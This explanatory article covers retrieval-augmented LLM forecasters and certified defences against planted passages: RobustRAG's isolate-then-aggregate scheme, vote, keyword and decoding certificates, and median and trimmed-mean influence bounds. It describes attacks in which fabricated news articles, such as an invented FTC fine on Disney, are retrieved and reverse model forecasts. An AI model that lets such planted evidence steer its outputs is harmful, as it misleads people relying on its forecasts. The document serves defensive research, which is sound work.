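# Forecasting from each retrieved passage separately: how far one planted passage can move the probability

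## How a planted passage reaches a forecast, and the idea of answering separately

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, past cases and general knowledge, rather than by fitting a statistical model to a series of numbers. Large language models can now do this, but their training data ends at some date, and most forecasting questions depend on what has happened since. Developers therefore build retrieval-augmented forecasters, which search for recent documents and use a language model to turn them into a probability.

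*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test on questions posed as of 1 July 2026, reports that search raised every model's accuracy score. Every model trailed the consensus of prediction markets without search, and the leading agents matched it with search. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents still did worse than a constant answer of 50%. Search also lets outsiders influence the forecast, because anyone who can publish a false story and get the search tool to retrieve it supplies part of the evidence.

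One family of defences is designed to limit how much any single piece of evidence can affect the answer. The system answers the question separately from each retrieved text, or from each small group of texts, and combines the answers by a fixed rule such as a vote or a median. Following a question through an ordinary forecaster first helps show what this approach can and cannot achieve.

### From a question to a probability

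Many later systems follow the design in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). One of the paper's sample questions, opened on 17 April 2023, was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. A language model first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes a search query for each, along with queries based directly on the original question. For an election, this produces searches on campaign finance and the economy as well as on polls. News services return articles from the permitted dates. A cheaper model then rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops the low-rated articles and summarises the rest.

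The system then places the top summaries, most relevant first, in a single prompt with the question and the rules for resolving it. Each piece of retrieved text in the prompt is a passage, and k is the number of passages. The model reasons in writing and states a probability. The same prompt can produce different probabilities on different tries, so the system samples several forecasts and takes a trimmed mean, an average that limits the weight of extreme values. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, use a close variant with six searches per question, a relevance rating from 1 to 6 for each article, and the median of five sampled forecasts.

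More recent forecasters search in a less orderly way. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs that uses several agents, each a separate run of the model with a search tool. The agents choose their own queries, basing each new one on what the earlier ones returned. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among their forecasts and searches again to settle them, and a statistical correction produces the final probability.

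Forecasters are usually graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Halawi and colleagues note that the score is strictly proper, meaning that someone who believes the probability is 0.8 gets the best expected score only by reporting 0.8.

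The Brier score measures how accurate a forecast is, not how far an attacker moved it. Suppose a false article moves a forecast from 0.2 to 0.8. If the event doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.04 to 0.64. If the event does happen, the score improves by the same amount, although the attacker moved the forecast just as far. A study of planted evidence therefore has to report both how far the forecast moved and how accurate it was.

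### What the attacker controls

The attackers in the literature range from very weak to nearly all-powerful. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, study the weakest attacker they could define. This attacker knows the forecasting question and can publish an article, but has no access to the model, the search tool or its queries, and gets no feedback. In one example, the question is the five-day return on Disney shares, and the attacker publishes an invented report that the US Federal Trade Commission has fined the company $2.5 billion. The article contains no forecast and no instructions to the model, so the system has to infer the effect on the return itself.

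Proofs need to assume a stronger attacker, because a guarantee that holds only against a clumsy one is worth little. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition of the attacker that most of this work builds on. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a language model retrieved text to work from.) The attacker controls up to k′ of the k retrieved passages, may write anything in them and may put them at any rank. The attacker may also know the whole system, including the model's weights, the archive, the user's question and every detail of the defence. A planted passage is one whose content the attacker controls. All others are called benign, even if they are useless or false.

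Xiang and colleagues distinguish two ways an attacker can use this budget. In the first, the attacker adds passages. The model still receives only k passages, so each addition pushes out the lowest-ranked benign one. With k = 10 and k′ = 1, the model loses only the tenth-ranked benign passage. In the second, the attacker chooses which of the retrieved passages to alter, so the model may lose the top-ranked one, perhaps the only one with the relevant fact. For the same k′, a guarantee against alteration is therefore harder to get than one against addition.

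The budget k′ counts the passages that reach the model, not the articles an attacker publishes. If an attacker publishes five articles, the retriever may return all of them or none. One article can also produce several passages. Zhang and Stadie cut their news archive into overlapping passages of 220 words, so a single article of 300 to 500 words makes two or three. A designer who sets k′ = 1 to allow for one fake article may therefore have set it too low.

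Xiang and colleagues argue that k′ should be small because, in web search, an attacker may push a page or two into the top results but is unlikely to control most of them. They also point out that if planted passages outnumber the benign ones that carry useful information, no method of combining passages can overcome the problem, and even a careful human reader with nothing else to go on would get the answer wrong.

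### Why a single prompt sets no limit

In the ordinary design, all k passages go into one prompt, and the forecast depends on the question and all the passages together. Nobody knows a useful bound on how far one passage can move the forecast. Changing one passage could in principle move it from 0.01 to 0.99, since the only firm constraint is that a probability lies between 0 and 1. The planted text can state a made-up fact that would settle the question, cast doubt on the other passages, or give the model instructions. Most models may resist most such texts, but no test can cover every possible text.

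Sampling several forecasts and taking their median removes the randomness of sampling but does not reduce the attacker's influence, because every sample comes from the same prompt, which contains the planted passage. A warning in the prompt is no better a defence. Zhang and Stadie told their models that the evidence might be unreliable and should be weighed critically, but a fabricated article at the top of the context still reversed most of the forecasts that had contradicted it.

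### Separate answers and a fixed rule

Xiang and colleagues call their alternative isolate-then-aggregate and their system RobustRAG. RobustRAG divides the k passages into groups of ω, gets one answer per group, and combines the answers with an aggregator, a rule that limits the effect of a few bad answers. There are m = ⌈k/ω⌉ groups, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each passage belongs to exactly one group, so k′ planted passages can spoil at most k′ answers. The remaining answers come from prompts that contain nothing the attacker wrote.

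Xiang and colleagues illustrate the method with six passages, one of them planted, split into three groups of two. In an invented example with the same arrangement, the question is whether a regulator will approve a merger this year. The two groups without the planted passage give probabilities of 0.30 and 0.35. The third contains a fake report that approval has already leaked, and gives 0.95. The forecast is the median of the three, 0.35. If a more persuasive passage pushed the third answer to 1, the median would still be 0.35, and an answer of 0 would lower it only to 0.30. With these two benign answers, the forecast stays between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the planted passage contains.

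With a plain mean instead of a median, the same three answers can give a forecast anywhere from 0.22 to 0.55, depending on the third. This limits the forecast more than a single prompt does, but the range is still wide enough to cross 50%. Answers in words have no median. For these, RobustRAG counts votes, counts keywords or adds up the model's probabilities for each next word.

Larger groups let the model connect facts from different passages, which usually improves an answer, but they leave fewer answers to combine. In the example, two planted passages in different groups would control two of the three answers, and therefore the median. With ω = 1 there would be six answers, and the two planted passages would control only a minority of them. With ω = k all the passages are in one group, as in the ordinary forecaster, and one planted passage can steer the output.

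When ω is larger than 1, an added passage also changes which benign passages share a group, because it moves everything ranked below it down a place. With six passages in adjacent pairs, the added passage can take any of six ranks, and Xiang and colleagues' procedure has to check them all. Those ranks leave three possibilities for the two pairs that don't contain the added passage, and a guarantee has to hold for each.

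### Many runs are not the same as isolated runs

Modern forecasting systems already average many runs, but this doesn't give the same protection as answering from each passage separately. Although no agent in the system of Alur and colleagues sees another's notes, they all search the same sources, so the same planted article can reach every one of them.

If anything, more searching gives a planted article more chances to be retrieved. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two deployed forecasters from their published descriptions, one with ten agents and the other with eight runs, and in about 90% of cases at least one agent or run retrieved the fake article. On the Disney question, seven of eight runs predicted a rise without the article, and the mean forecast was +1.4%. With the article in the archive, seven of eight predicted a fall, and the mean was −2.4%. Taking a vote or the median would not have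 corrected that forecast, because most runs now predicted a fall.

Zhang and Stadie tested partitioned retrieval to add the missing isolation. They split the archive into eight disjoint parts, had each of eight runs search only one part, and took the median forecast. A passage stored in one part can then reach only one run. They conclude that one article cannot move the median, which is slightly too strong, because changing one forecast out of eight can shift the median towards its neighbours, but no further. The shift is small if the other runs roughly agree.

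When an agent bases each query on earlier results, a planted passage it finds early can redirect the rest of the search and so determine which benign passages it sees. Splitting the archive before the search also deals with this problem, whereas giving each retrieved passage its own prompt afterwards would not undo the selection. The definition of Xiang and colleagues avoids the problem by starting from a fixed list of k results. This fits the older pipeline of Halawi and colleagues, where the model writes its queries before reading any articles.

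The last step can also undo the isolation. If another language model reads all the separate answers with their reasoning and writes the final forecast, the planted text can influence that forecast through the reasoning it produced. In tests without an attacker, Alur and colleagues found that a model asked to merge several forecasts gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average. An answer based on a planted passage will often be an outlier. A median gives that answer only one place in the ordering, however well argued it is.

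### A certificate and a test measure different things

The usual way to evaluate a defence is to attack it and count the successes. Suppose a researcher plants one article for each of 100 questions and 12 forecasts change sides. The defence failed on those 12, but the researcher knows only that these particular articles did not work on the other 88. Better articles might change 40 of those. Xiang and colleagues call this kind of evaluation a common pitfall in AI security, where stronger attacks designed with the defence in mind have repeatedly overturned claims of robustness.

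A certificate is a proved limit on what any attacker with at most k′ planted passages can do to one particular output. The merger example includes a simple one. It holds whatever the planted passage contains, because the argument used only the benign answers and the way a median works. When the output is a number, the certificate is an influence bound, the interval in which the forecast must stay. If the whole interval lies below 0.5, no attacker with at most k′ planted passages can push the forecast above 0.5.

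Each certificate covers one output, and some outputs get none. For a set of questions with known answers, researchers therefore report the share they can certify. In Xiang and colleagues' illustration, a certified accuracy of 80% would guarantee correct answers to 80% of the questions, whatever the attacker writes in up to k′ passages for each. The answers to the other 20% might or might not be correct under a real attack. Worst-case accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under a tested attack, and the gap between the two can be wide.

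A certificate for k′ = 1 gives no protection if a second planted passage gets in. It also does not guarantee that the benign passages are right, and they may be mistaken or out of date. In the merger example, the forecast would stay between 0.30 and 0.35 even if the regulator was about to approve the deal and the genuine reporting had missed it.

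## What is proved for votes, keywords and generated text

The certificate in the merger example relied on how a median treats an extreme value. For answers in words, Xiang and colleagues prove results for three other rules: a majority vote, a count of keywords, and a sum of the model's probabilities for each next word. They first presented the work as a workshop poster in 2024, which used a separate prompt for each passage. The revised version also allows groups of passages.

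### What robustness means for a text answer

Suppose a question has a reference answer g, and an evaluator M gives each possible response r a score M(r, g). Let R be the set of all responses that the system could give under some attack with k′ planted passages. The system has τ-certifiable robustness on that question if

M(r, g) ≥ τ for every r in R.

The largest τ that satisfies this is the lowest score in R, which is the quality of the answer under the worst attack within the budget. In an ordinary system nobody can list R, because an attacker can write infinitely many passages. An aggregator makes a proof possible when it reduces R to a set small enough to check in full.

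For short answers, Xiang and colleagues use an evaluator that gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response and 0 otherwise. τ is then 0 or 1 for each question, and its average over a test set is the certified accuracy. This match is crude, because the response "Vienna, not Lisbon" scores 1 when the reference answer is "Lisbon".

The longer texts were short biographies, which a language model graded from 0 to 100 against a reference that GPT-4 had written from the person's Wikipedia article. A τ of 50 means no attack within the budget can bring the grade below 50. This guarantee applies to the grade, so any mistakes the grader makes carry over into it.

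All three proofs start from the k − k′ highest-ranked benign passages, which stay in the list when an attacker adds k′ others. If each passage has its own prompt and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the answers from those k − k′ passages don't change. The proofs hold them fixed and allow the other k′ answers to be anything.

### Majority vote

In a multiple-choice question, each passage's answer is a vote for one of the options or an abstention. Suppose the leading option has a votes and the runner-up has b among the k − k′ surviving benign answers. Planted passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up and cannot remove votes from the leader. If a − b > k′, the leader wins under every attack, so R contains a single answer.

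Suppose, as an invented example, that the question is whether a regulator will approve, block or postpone a merger, with ten passages and k′ = 1. Of the nine surviving benign answers, five are "approve", three are "block" and one is an abstention, so "approve" leads by two. A planted passage can at most add one vote for "block", which makes the count five to four, and "approve" still wins.

Now suppose two of the nine abstain and the others split four to three. A planted vote for "block" produces a tie, so the outcome depends on the system's tie rule. The lead of one is not larger than k′, so the question gets no certificate. The answer might still survive if the tie rule favours it or the attacker fails to get the vote, but the proof assumes neither.

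A larger k′ makes the condition harder to meet because the proof drops another benign passage and requires a bigger lead. If k′ = 2 in the first example and the ninth passage was an "approve" vote, the eight remaining passages split four to three. The lead falls to one, but it now has to be more than two.

Abstentions matter for the same reason. A passage on an unrelated merger should produce an abstention rather than a guess, but an abstention does not help outvote a planted passage. If only three of ten retrieved passages are relevant to the question, the vote is effectively among those three, or fewer if one ranks low enough to drop out.

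An attacker who alters a passage can turn a vote for the leader into one for the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the lead among all k clean answers is more than 2k′, altering k′ passages therefore cannot change the outcome. Xiang and colleagues check this case by trying every choice of k′ passages to remove and testing the rest as before. They could certify 71% of multiple-choice questions against one added passage, but only 59% against one altered passage.

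The same condition also limits the group size. With m = ⌈k/ω⌉ groups, at least m − k′ answers are free of planted text. Even if they all agree, their lead is m − k′, which must be larger than k′, so a vote can be certified only if m > 2k′. With ten passages and k′ = 1, groups of four give three answers, two of them clean, and both clean answers must agree. Groups of five give one clean answer and one planted answer, so no certificate is possible. With k′ = 2, groups can hold at most two passages.

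When ω is larger than 1, the procedure calculates τ from the clean groups for each set of ranks that the planted passages could take, and keeps the lowest value. With k = 10, there are 10 possible positions for one added passage and 120 combinations for three. In an alteration attack, the attacker also chooses which passages to remove, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations for three, although many of them leave the same clean groups and can share one calculation.

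### The same argument for training data

The idea of limiting an attacker to a few votes predates this work on retrieval. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used it against attackers who tamper with an image classifier's training data. They divide the training set into disjoint parts, train a separate classifier on each part, and return the class with the most votes. Adding or removing one training image changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

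Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part using only the image itself. In practice, they add up its pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. An attacker who adds an image therefore cannot move any other image to a different part. RobustRAG groups passages by rank, so an added passage can move other passages to different groups.

Their theorem gives, for each classification, a number of training examples that an attacker can add or remove without changing the result. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, that number is (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down, with one vote first subtracted from the difference if the runner-up would win a tie. For a vote of 30 to 20, it is five if the winner would take a tie and four otherwise. The difference is halved because a corrupted classifier can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, as an altered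 passage can. RobustRAG's condition against added passages does not divide by two because the calculation has already removed the benign passages that drop out.

Levine and Feizi could certify at least half the test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, they could certify at least half against nine. Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes but leaves each classifier less to learn from. In retrieval, ω controls the same trade-off. Zhang and Stadie's partitioned retrieval, which they tested on forecasters, splits a news archive in the same way.

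### Counting keywords

A vote works badly on free text because answers that mean the same thing can be worded differently. Xiang and colleagues give the example of "Mount Everest" and "Everest", which a simple vote would count as different answers. It would also count 31% and 32% as different answers, so it is a poor rule for forecasts. Xiang and colleagues' keyword method counts the words that the separate answers share and has the model write a final answer from the most common ones.

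The model answers the question from each passage or group separately, with an instruction to say "I don't know" if it finds no relevant information. The system sets aside these abstentions and counts the remaining answers, n. From each remaining answer, it extracts informative words (such as names, nouns, numbers and adjectives), reduced to their dictionary forms, and phrases made up of neighbouring informative words. A word counts only once per answer, so one planted passage can raise any word's count by at most one.

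The system then keeps the words that appear in at least μ answers, where

μ = min(αn, β).

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α = 0.3 and β = 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, a word has to appear in three of them. If only five do, the threshold is 1.5, so a word has to appear in two. A fixed threshold of three would remove every word if only two passages produced an answer.

Finally, the system sorts the surviving words alphabetically and gives them to the model in a new prompt with the question. This prompt contains no passages or complete answers, so a planted instruction to ignore the question can't appear there as a sentence, though words or a phrase from it could if enough answers contained them. If the words instead stayed in order of first appearance, an attacker could rearrange them by changing the passages' ranks, and the proof would have to cover every order.

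The certificate again starts from the k − k′ surviving benign answers, of which n are not abstentions. The attacker can affect the threshold as well as the counts, because a planted passage may lead to an answer, which raises n, or to an abstention, which doesn't. Let e be the number of planted passages that lead to an answer. The procedure tries each e from 0 to k′, with the threshold μ′ = min(α(n + e), β), and sorts the words from the benign answers by their counts:

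- Words with a count of at least μ′ are always in the final prompt. Planted passages can't lower a count.
- Words with a count below μ′ − e never get in, even if every planted answer repeats them.
- Words with a count from μ′ − e up to, but not including, μ′ get in only if the attacker adds enough mentions.

The attacker controls only which words in the last group appear. The procedure takes every combination of these words, adds the words that are always present, and has the model answer each resulting prompt. R is the set of answers, and τ is the lowest score among them.

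Suppose the question is which city will host a summit, with ten passages and k′ = 1. Nine benign passages survive and three of them lead to abstentions, so n = 6. "Lisbon" appears in four answers, "Vienna" in two and "Oslo" in one. If the planted passage leads to an answer, the threshold is μ′ = 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. "Lisbon" is kept whatever that answer says, "Vienna" is kept if the answer mentions it, and "Oslo" is excluded because its count can't exceed two. If the planted passage leads to an abstention, the threshold is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and both "Lisbon" and "Vienna" are kept.

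There are therefore only two possible final prompts, one with "Lisbon" alone and one with both cities. If the model answers "Lisbon" to both prompts, τ is 1. If it answers "Vienna" to the prompt with both cities, τ is 0, although twice as many benign answers support Lisbon. The final prompt doesn't include the counts, so nothing in it shows which city had more support.

In this example, a new name such as "Geneva" can't enter because one planted answer gives it a count of one, below both thresholds. The written procedure assumes that new words can't enter, since it considers only words that already occur in benign answers. This assumption holds as long as μ′ is larger than e. If μ′ is at most e, a word that occurs in all the planted answers meets the threshold without appearing in any benign answer, and the attacker can put any word into the final prompt.

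This condition follows from the arithmetic, though Xiang and colleagues do not state it, and it limits which certificates are valid. With α = 0.3 and one planted passage, at least three of the surviving benign passages have to lead to an answer. With β = 3, the threshold never rises above three, so three planted passages can always introduce a new word. A designer who wants protection against k′ planted passages has to set β above k′, which loses some accuracy when nobody is attacking because a higher threshold also removes useful words.

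Ten words under the attacker's control make 1,024 combinations, and fifteen make 32,768, each of which needs its own call to the model. If the attacker controls more than fifteen words, the procedure stops and sets τ to 0. The question then counts as a failure even though the answer might have been the same for every combination, so certified accuracy can understate how robust the system is. This would happen often with long answers, so for biographies Xiang and colleagues had the model list short phrases instead of writing full text, and kept only phrases of more than two words.

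### Adding up next-word probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Decoding aggregation combines these probabilities across passages to choose each token of a single answer, instead of first generating a complete answer from each passage.

The system first drops any passage for which the model outputs "I don't know" with a probability of at least 0.99. For each remaining passage, it gives the model the question, that passage and the answer so far, and obtains the probabilities for the next token. It adds these up across passages and compares the two tokens with the highest sums. If the gap between them is larger than a margin η, the system writes the leading token. Otherwise, it writes the no-retrieval token, which the model predicts from the question and the answer so far without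 any passage. It chooses each token this way until the answer ends.

The no-retrieval token is a useful fallback in long texts, where grammar and context often determine the next word. In an answer of two or three words, nearly every token depends on the evidence, and a model without passages will often get the answer wrong. Xiang and colleagues therefore set η to 0 for short answers and higher for biographies.

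The certificate relies on each probability being between 0 and 1. Let m′ be the number of prompts that contain planted text, and let A and B be the highest and second-highest sums from the clean prompts alone. The planted prompts can add at most m′ to either sum, so they can shift the gap A − B by at most m′ in either direction. If A − B − m′ > η, the leading token always wins. If A − B + m′ ≤ η, the system always falls back on the no-retrieval token. The runner-up can win only if m′ > A − B + η, so m′ must be larger than η.

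The table lists the resulting cases, where d is the absolute difference between η and m′. The last column gives a worked example.

| Gap from clean prompts | Possible next token under attack | Example: η = 4, m′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A − B > η + m′ | The leading token | Gap above 5 |
| d < A − B ≤ η + m′ | The leading token or the no-retrieval token | Gap above 3 and up to 5 |
| 0 < A − B ≤ η − m′ | The no-retrieval token | Gap up to 3 |
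| Any other gap | Possibly a token the attacker chose, so the certificate fails | Does not occur |

In the second row, the attacker can choose between two tokens. The rest of the answer may depend on that choice, because every later prompt includes the answer so far. The procedure therefore has to continue from both tokens, and each continuation may branch again, so the possible answers form a tree. If no step falls in the last row, the tree ends in a finite set of complete answers, and τ is the lowest score among them. If any step in the tree falls in the last row, τ is 0.

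Twenty two-way choices along each path give 2²⁰ possible answers, just over a million. In their first version, which compared averages instead of sums, Xiang and colleagues found that certifying the biographies exceeded their budget at margins of 0.3 and below. An average of 0.3 over ten passages corresponds to a sum of 3. They reported approximate results from subsampling for one low-margin setting. Such results are estimates rather than proofs, because a minimum taken over only some of the possible answers can miss the worst one.

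The attacker has more influence over a certified answer than a reader may infer from the table. At each two-way step, the attacker can choose the token that takes the text in a more harmful direction, and a series of these choices may produce a misleading paragraph even if the attacker supplied none of its tokens. The procedure therefore scores every complete answer, because checking each token separately would miss the combined effect.

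For short answers with η = 0, there is no tree and the middle rows of the table do not apply. The certificate fails unless every token has a gap of more than m′. Differences in wording can make it fail. If five clean prompts strongly favour "Mount" as the first token and four favour "Everest", the gap is about one, which is too small to withstand one planted passage, even though all nine support the same answer. This mostly affects the first token, because all the prompts then continue from the same beginning.

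This method also needs the model's probabilities at every step, which not all providers supply conveniently. Xiang and colleagues ran it on models whose weights they could download, but not on GPT-3.5, whose interface would have required a separate call for each token and each passage, with the model processing the whole prompt again every time. Keyword counting needs only the text of the answers and works with any model.

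### What the proofs assume

Each proof assumes that the answer to a clean prompt is fixed. Xiang and colleagues ensure this with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. GPT-3.5 offered no fully deterministic setting, so they averaged its results over five runs. Those results are measurements of how the defence behaved, not strict guarantees. Levine and Feizi sorted the training examples and fixed the random seed so that the same data always produced the same classifier. A forecaster that samples several answers to each prompt, as Halawi and colleagues' system does, would need changes to meet this assumption.

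The clean answers must also contain enough support for one conclusion. In the simplest case, this means that useful benign passages outnumber the planted ones. A majority isn't always enough, since a vote can fail when the useful passages disagree and a keyword can fail when its count is too low. The proofs don't establish that real searches return enough useful passages, but certified accuracy gives an indication of how often they do.

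A certificate of accuracy also needs a reference answer. Without one, the procedure can still list the possible responses and check whether they are all the same, but not whether they are right. This is a particular problem in forecasting, because an open question has no correct answer yet. Researchers can calculate an accuracy certificate for past questions with known outcomes and use it to estimate how the system will do on new ones.

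The certification procedure is separate from the defence. Xiang and colleagues run it offline, on passages they take to be clean, to measure the system before anyone relies on it. In operation, the system may receive planted passages and can't identify them, so it can't run the same calculation on a live question and warn the user when the certificate fails.

For a plain vote, a simpler check during operation can show that planted passages did not decide the result. Replacing one planted passage with a clean one changes the leader's margin by at most two votes. So if at most k′ passages are planted and the leader is ahead by more than 2k′ votes in the actual count, the same option would have won on the clean list. For example, with seven votes for "approve", two for "block" and one abstention, the lead of five is enough for k′ = 2, because changing two "approve" votes to "block" would still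 leave "approve" ahead by five to four.

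## What is proved for a probability

A forecast is a number, so a rule for combining forecasts can use the fact that 15% is close to 16% and far from 90%. The rules for text don't use this, because they treat two answers as either the same or different.

### Why the rules for text don't suit numbers

Suppose nine passages lead to forecasts of 11%, 12%, and so on to 19%. The forecasts agree closely, but no number occurs twice. With nine answers, the keyword rule of Xiang and colleagues keeps only words that occur in at least two of them, so it deletes every number. A word such as "unlikely" may remain, and the model must then convert it into a probability, which could be 5% or 30%.

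Adding up next-token probabilities works poorly when forecasts fall on either side of a round number. If five passages support 19% and four support 20%, the total for the first digit "1" exceeds the total for "2" by about one. A single planted passage can close that gap, so the answer gets no certificate even though the benign forecasts differ by only one percentage point. If "2" ends up with the higher total, the model has to continue a number that begins with 2 on the five prompts that supported 19%, and on some it may add a 9, which can produce a false 29%. A model that writes "19" as one token avoids this error, but the rule still treats 19 and 20 as no more alike than 19 and 90.

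A designer could instead divide the scale into ten bins and count each passage's forecast as a vote for the bin it falls in. The jumps then occur at the bin edges. With five forecasts of 19% and four of 21%, the bin from 10% to 20% wins by one vote. Changing one 19% to 21% makes the next bin win, and the reported probability, which is the midpoint of the winning bin, goes from 15% to 25%. Wider bins have fewer edges but make each jump larger.

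Another option is to ask for a plain "yes" or "no" for each passage and record the probability that the model gives to the token "yes". The mean of these probabilities is a forecast that varies smoothly, and it has the same bound as any other mean of numbers between 0 and 1.

### How far planted forecasts can move an average

Bounds for the mean, the median and the trimmed mean follow from their definitions. The short derivations here do not come from a paper on forecasting, although the one for the median matches a published lemma on predicting numbers.

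Each of the k clean passages gets its own prompt, and the resulting forecasts, sorted from lowest to highest, are x(1), x(2), …, x(k). The attacker can replace up to k′ of these forecasts with any numbers from 0 to 1. This covers an attacker who alters passages, and also one who adds them, because the list still has k passages.

When the final probability is the mean of k forecasts, replacing one forecast changes their sum by at most 1, so replacing k′ of them moves the mean by at most k′/k. The exact limits depend on the forecasts. The mean is highest when an attacker replaces the k′ lowest forecasts with 1, and lowest when the attacker replaces the k′ highest with 0.

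**Median.** With an odd number of forecasts, k = 2h + 1, the median is x(h+1). To raise it, the attacker's best move is again to replace the k′ lowest values with 1. The remaining values each move down k′ places in the order, so the middle place now holds what used to be x(h+1+k′). The same argument applies in the other direction. For k′ ≤ h, the median therefore stays between

x(h+1−k′) and x(h+1+k′).

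Both ends are clean forecasts. If k′ is larger than h, the attacker controls the middle place and can put any number there.

**Trimmed mean.** This rule drops the t lowest and t highest values and averages the other k − 2t. Suppose t is at least 1 and the attacker replaces the lowest value with 1. The average then loses x(t+1) and gains x(k−t+1), so it rises by

(x(k−t+1) − x(t+1)) / (k − 2t).

No other single replacement raises the average further. The largest fall is (x(k−t) − x(t)) / (k − 2t). As long as k′ ≤ t, every value in the average still lies within the range of the clean forecasts.

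The table gives each rule's interval, rounded to two decimals, for nine invented forecasts: 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.60.

| Forecasts replaced (k′) | Median | Trimmed mean (t = 2) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.46 | 0.08 to 0.51 |
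| 4 | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.62 | 0.06 to 0.61 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.78 | 0.04 to 0.70 |

The trimmed mean does slightly better than the median against one replacement. Against three, it drops only two values at each end, so one planted value stays in the average. With five replacements, the attacker has a majority and can move the median to any probability, while the mean can't go above 0.70.

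The interval is narrower if the attacker can only add passages, because the defender knows which benign passage drops out. The other eight keep the median between 0.12 and 0.15 if the lowest-ranked passage gave the forecast of 0.60, and between 0.15 and 0.20 if it gave the forecast of 0.05. The interval for alteration is 0.12 to 0.20 because it has to cover both cases.

The bound on the mean depends on probabilities having a fixed range. Some questions in Zhang and Stadie's tests are about stock returns, which have no such range, so a single absurd answer can move the mean a long way. The median's interval doesn't depend on a fixed range, because its endpoints are other forecasts.

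### Even numbers of forecasts

With k = 2h forecasts, the usual median is the average of the two middle values, x(h) and x(h+1). Replacing k′ of the forecasts, where k′ is smaller than h, can lower the median as far as the average of x(h−k′) and x(h+1−k′), or raise it as far as the average of x(h+k′) and x(h+1+k′).

Leaving out the 0.60 from the example gives eight forecasts with a median of 0.135. If an attacker replaces one of them, the median stays between 0.11 and 0.175. Replacing four, half the list, is enough to put a planted number in one of the two middle places and raise the median as high as 0.65, the average of 0.30 and 1. With nine forecasts, the attacker must replace five to move the median outside the range of the clean values.

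The partitioned retrieval that Zhang and Stadie tested uses eight runs, so the even rule applies. A ninth run would raise the number of planted forecasts the median can withstand from three to four.

### Averages of log-odds

Forecasters sometimes average log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which grow without limit as p approaches 1, so a single extreme forecast can outweigh all the others. If nine forecasts are all 0.15, changing one of them to 0.999999 raises the combined forecast to about 0.50, and changing it to 1 − 10⁻¹² raises the combined forecast to about 0.82.

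Capping each forecast restores a bound. If no forecast can go below c or above 1 − c, k′ replacements change the average log-odds by at most (2k′/k) × ln((1 − c)/c). With limits of 0.01 and 0.99, replacing one of the nine forecasts of 0.15 leaves the result between about 0.11 and 0.26. The system has to cap the forecasts before averaging them, because if it capped only the final forecast, one planted passage could still push that forecast to the cap.

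Some systems also correct the combined forecast. Zhang and Stadie's rebuilt version of the AIA Forecaster, for example, uses an extremising correction, which pushes probabilities away from 0.5. A bound still holds after a fixed correction that preserves the order of forecasts, but the ends of the interval change. Multiplying log-odds by 1.5 narrows an interval of 0.12 to 0.20 to about 0.05 to 0.11, but widens one of 0.45 to 0.55 to about 0.43 to 0.57.

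### Withstanding many planted forecasts is different from moving little

Statisticians often recommend the median for its high breakdown point, the share of values that someone has to corrupt before the result can become arbitrary. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, give it as 50% for the median and 0 for the mean. Their figure for the mean assumes unbounded values. Replacing one value can't make a mean of probabilities arbitrary, because every probability lies between 0 and 1.

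A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee a small influence bound. Suppose five forecasts are 0.1 and four are 0.9, so the median is 0.1. Changing one of the five to 0.9 moves the median by 0.8, to 0.9. The mean starts at about 0.46, and changing one forecast can move it by at most 0.1 in either direction. A trimmed mean with t = 2 can move by 0.16.

Benign passages can easily produce such a split. If five articles appeared before a decisive vote in parliament and four appeared after it, the forecasts may fall into two groups with nothing between them. The median then falls in the larger group, and one planted passage can determine which group is larger. In the earlier example, the median is stable because several clean forecasts lie close to the middle.

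The three separate bounds don't cover a procedure that calculates all three intervals and reports whichever average has the narrowest. Such a procedure is a new aggregator, because the forecasts influence the choice of rule and the attacker controls some of the forecasts. Choosing the rule in advance, on past questions, avoids the problem.

### From an interval to a Brier score

If a forecast has to stay between L and U, its worst possible Brier score is (1 − L)² when the event happens and U² when it doesn't. For the median in the example, with one replacement, L is 0.12 and U is 0.20. The clean forecast of 0.15 scores 0.72 if the event happens, and an attack can worsen that only to 0.77. If the event doesn't happen, an attack can raise the score from about 0.02 to 0.04.

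On the same nine forecasts, the mean's score can worsen more than the median's. It can worsen from 0.64 to 0.75 if the event happens, and from 0.04 to 0.09 if it doesn't. In the split example, the median's score can worsen from 0.01 to 0.81 if the event doesn't happen.

For a set of resolved questions, a researcher can take the worst Brier score for each question, given its actual outcome, and average them. This average bounds how bad the mean Brier score can get under any attack within the budget, much as certified accuracy does for text answers. The average can be good even if a few questions have very wide intervals, so the widths are worth reporting too.

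### Turning a threshold into a vote

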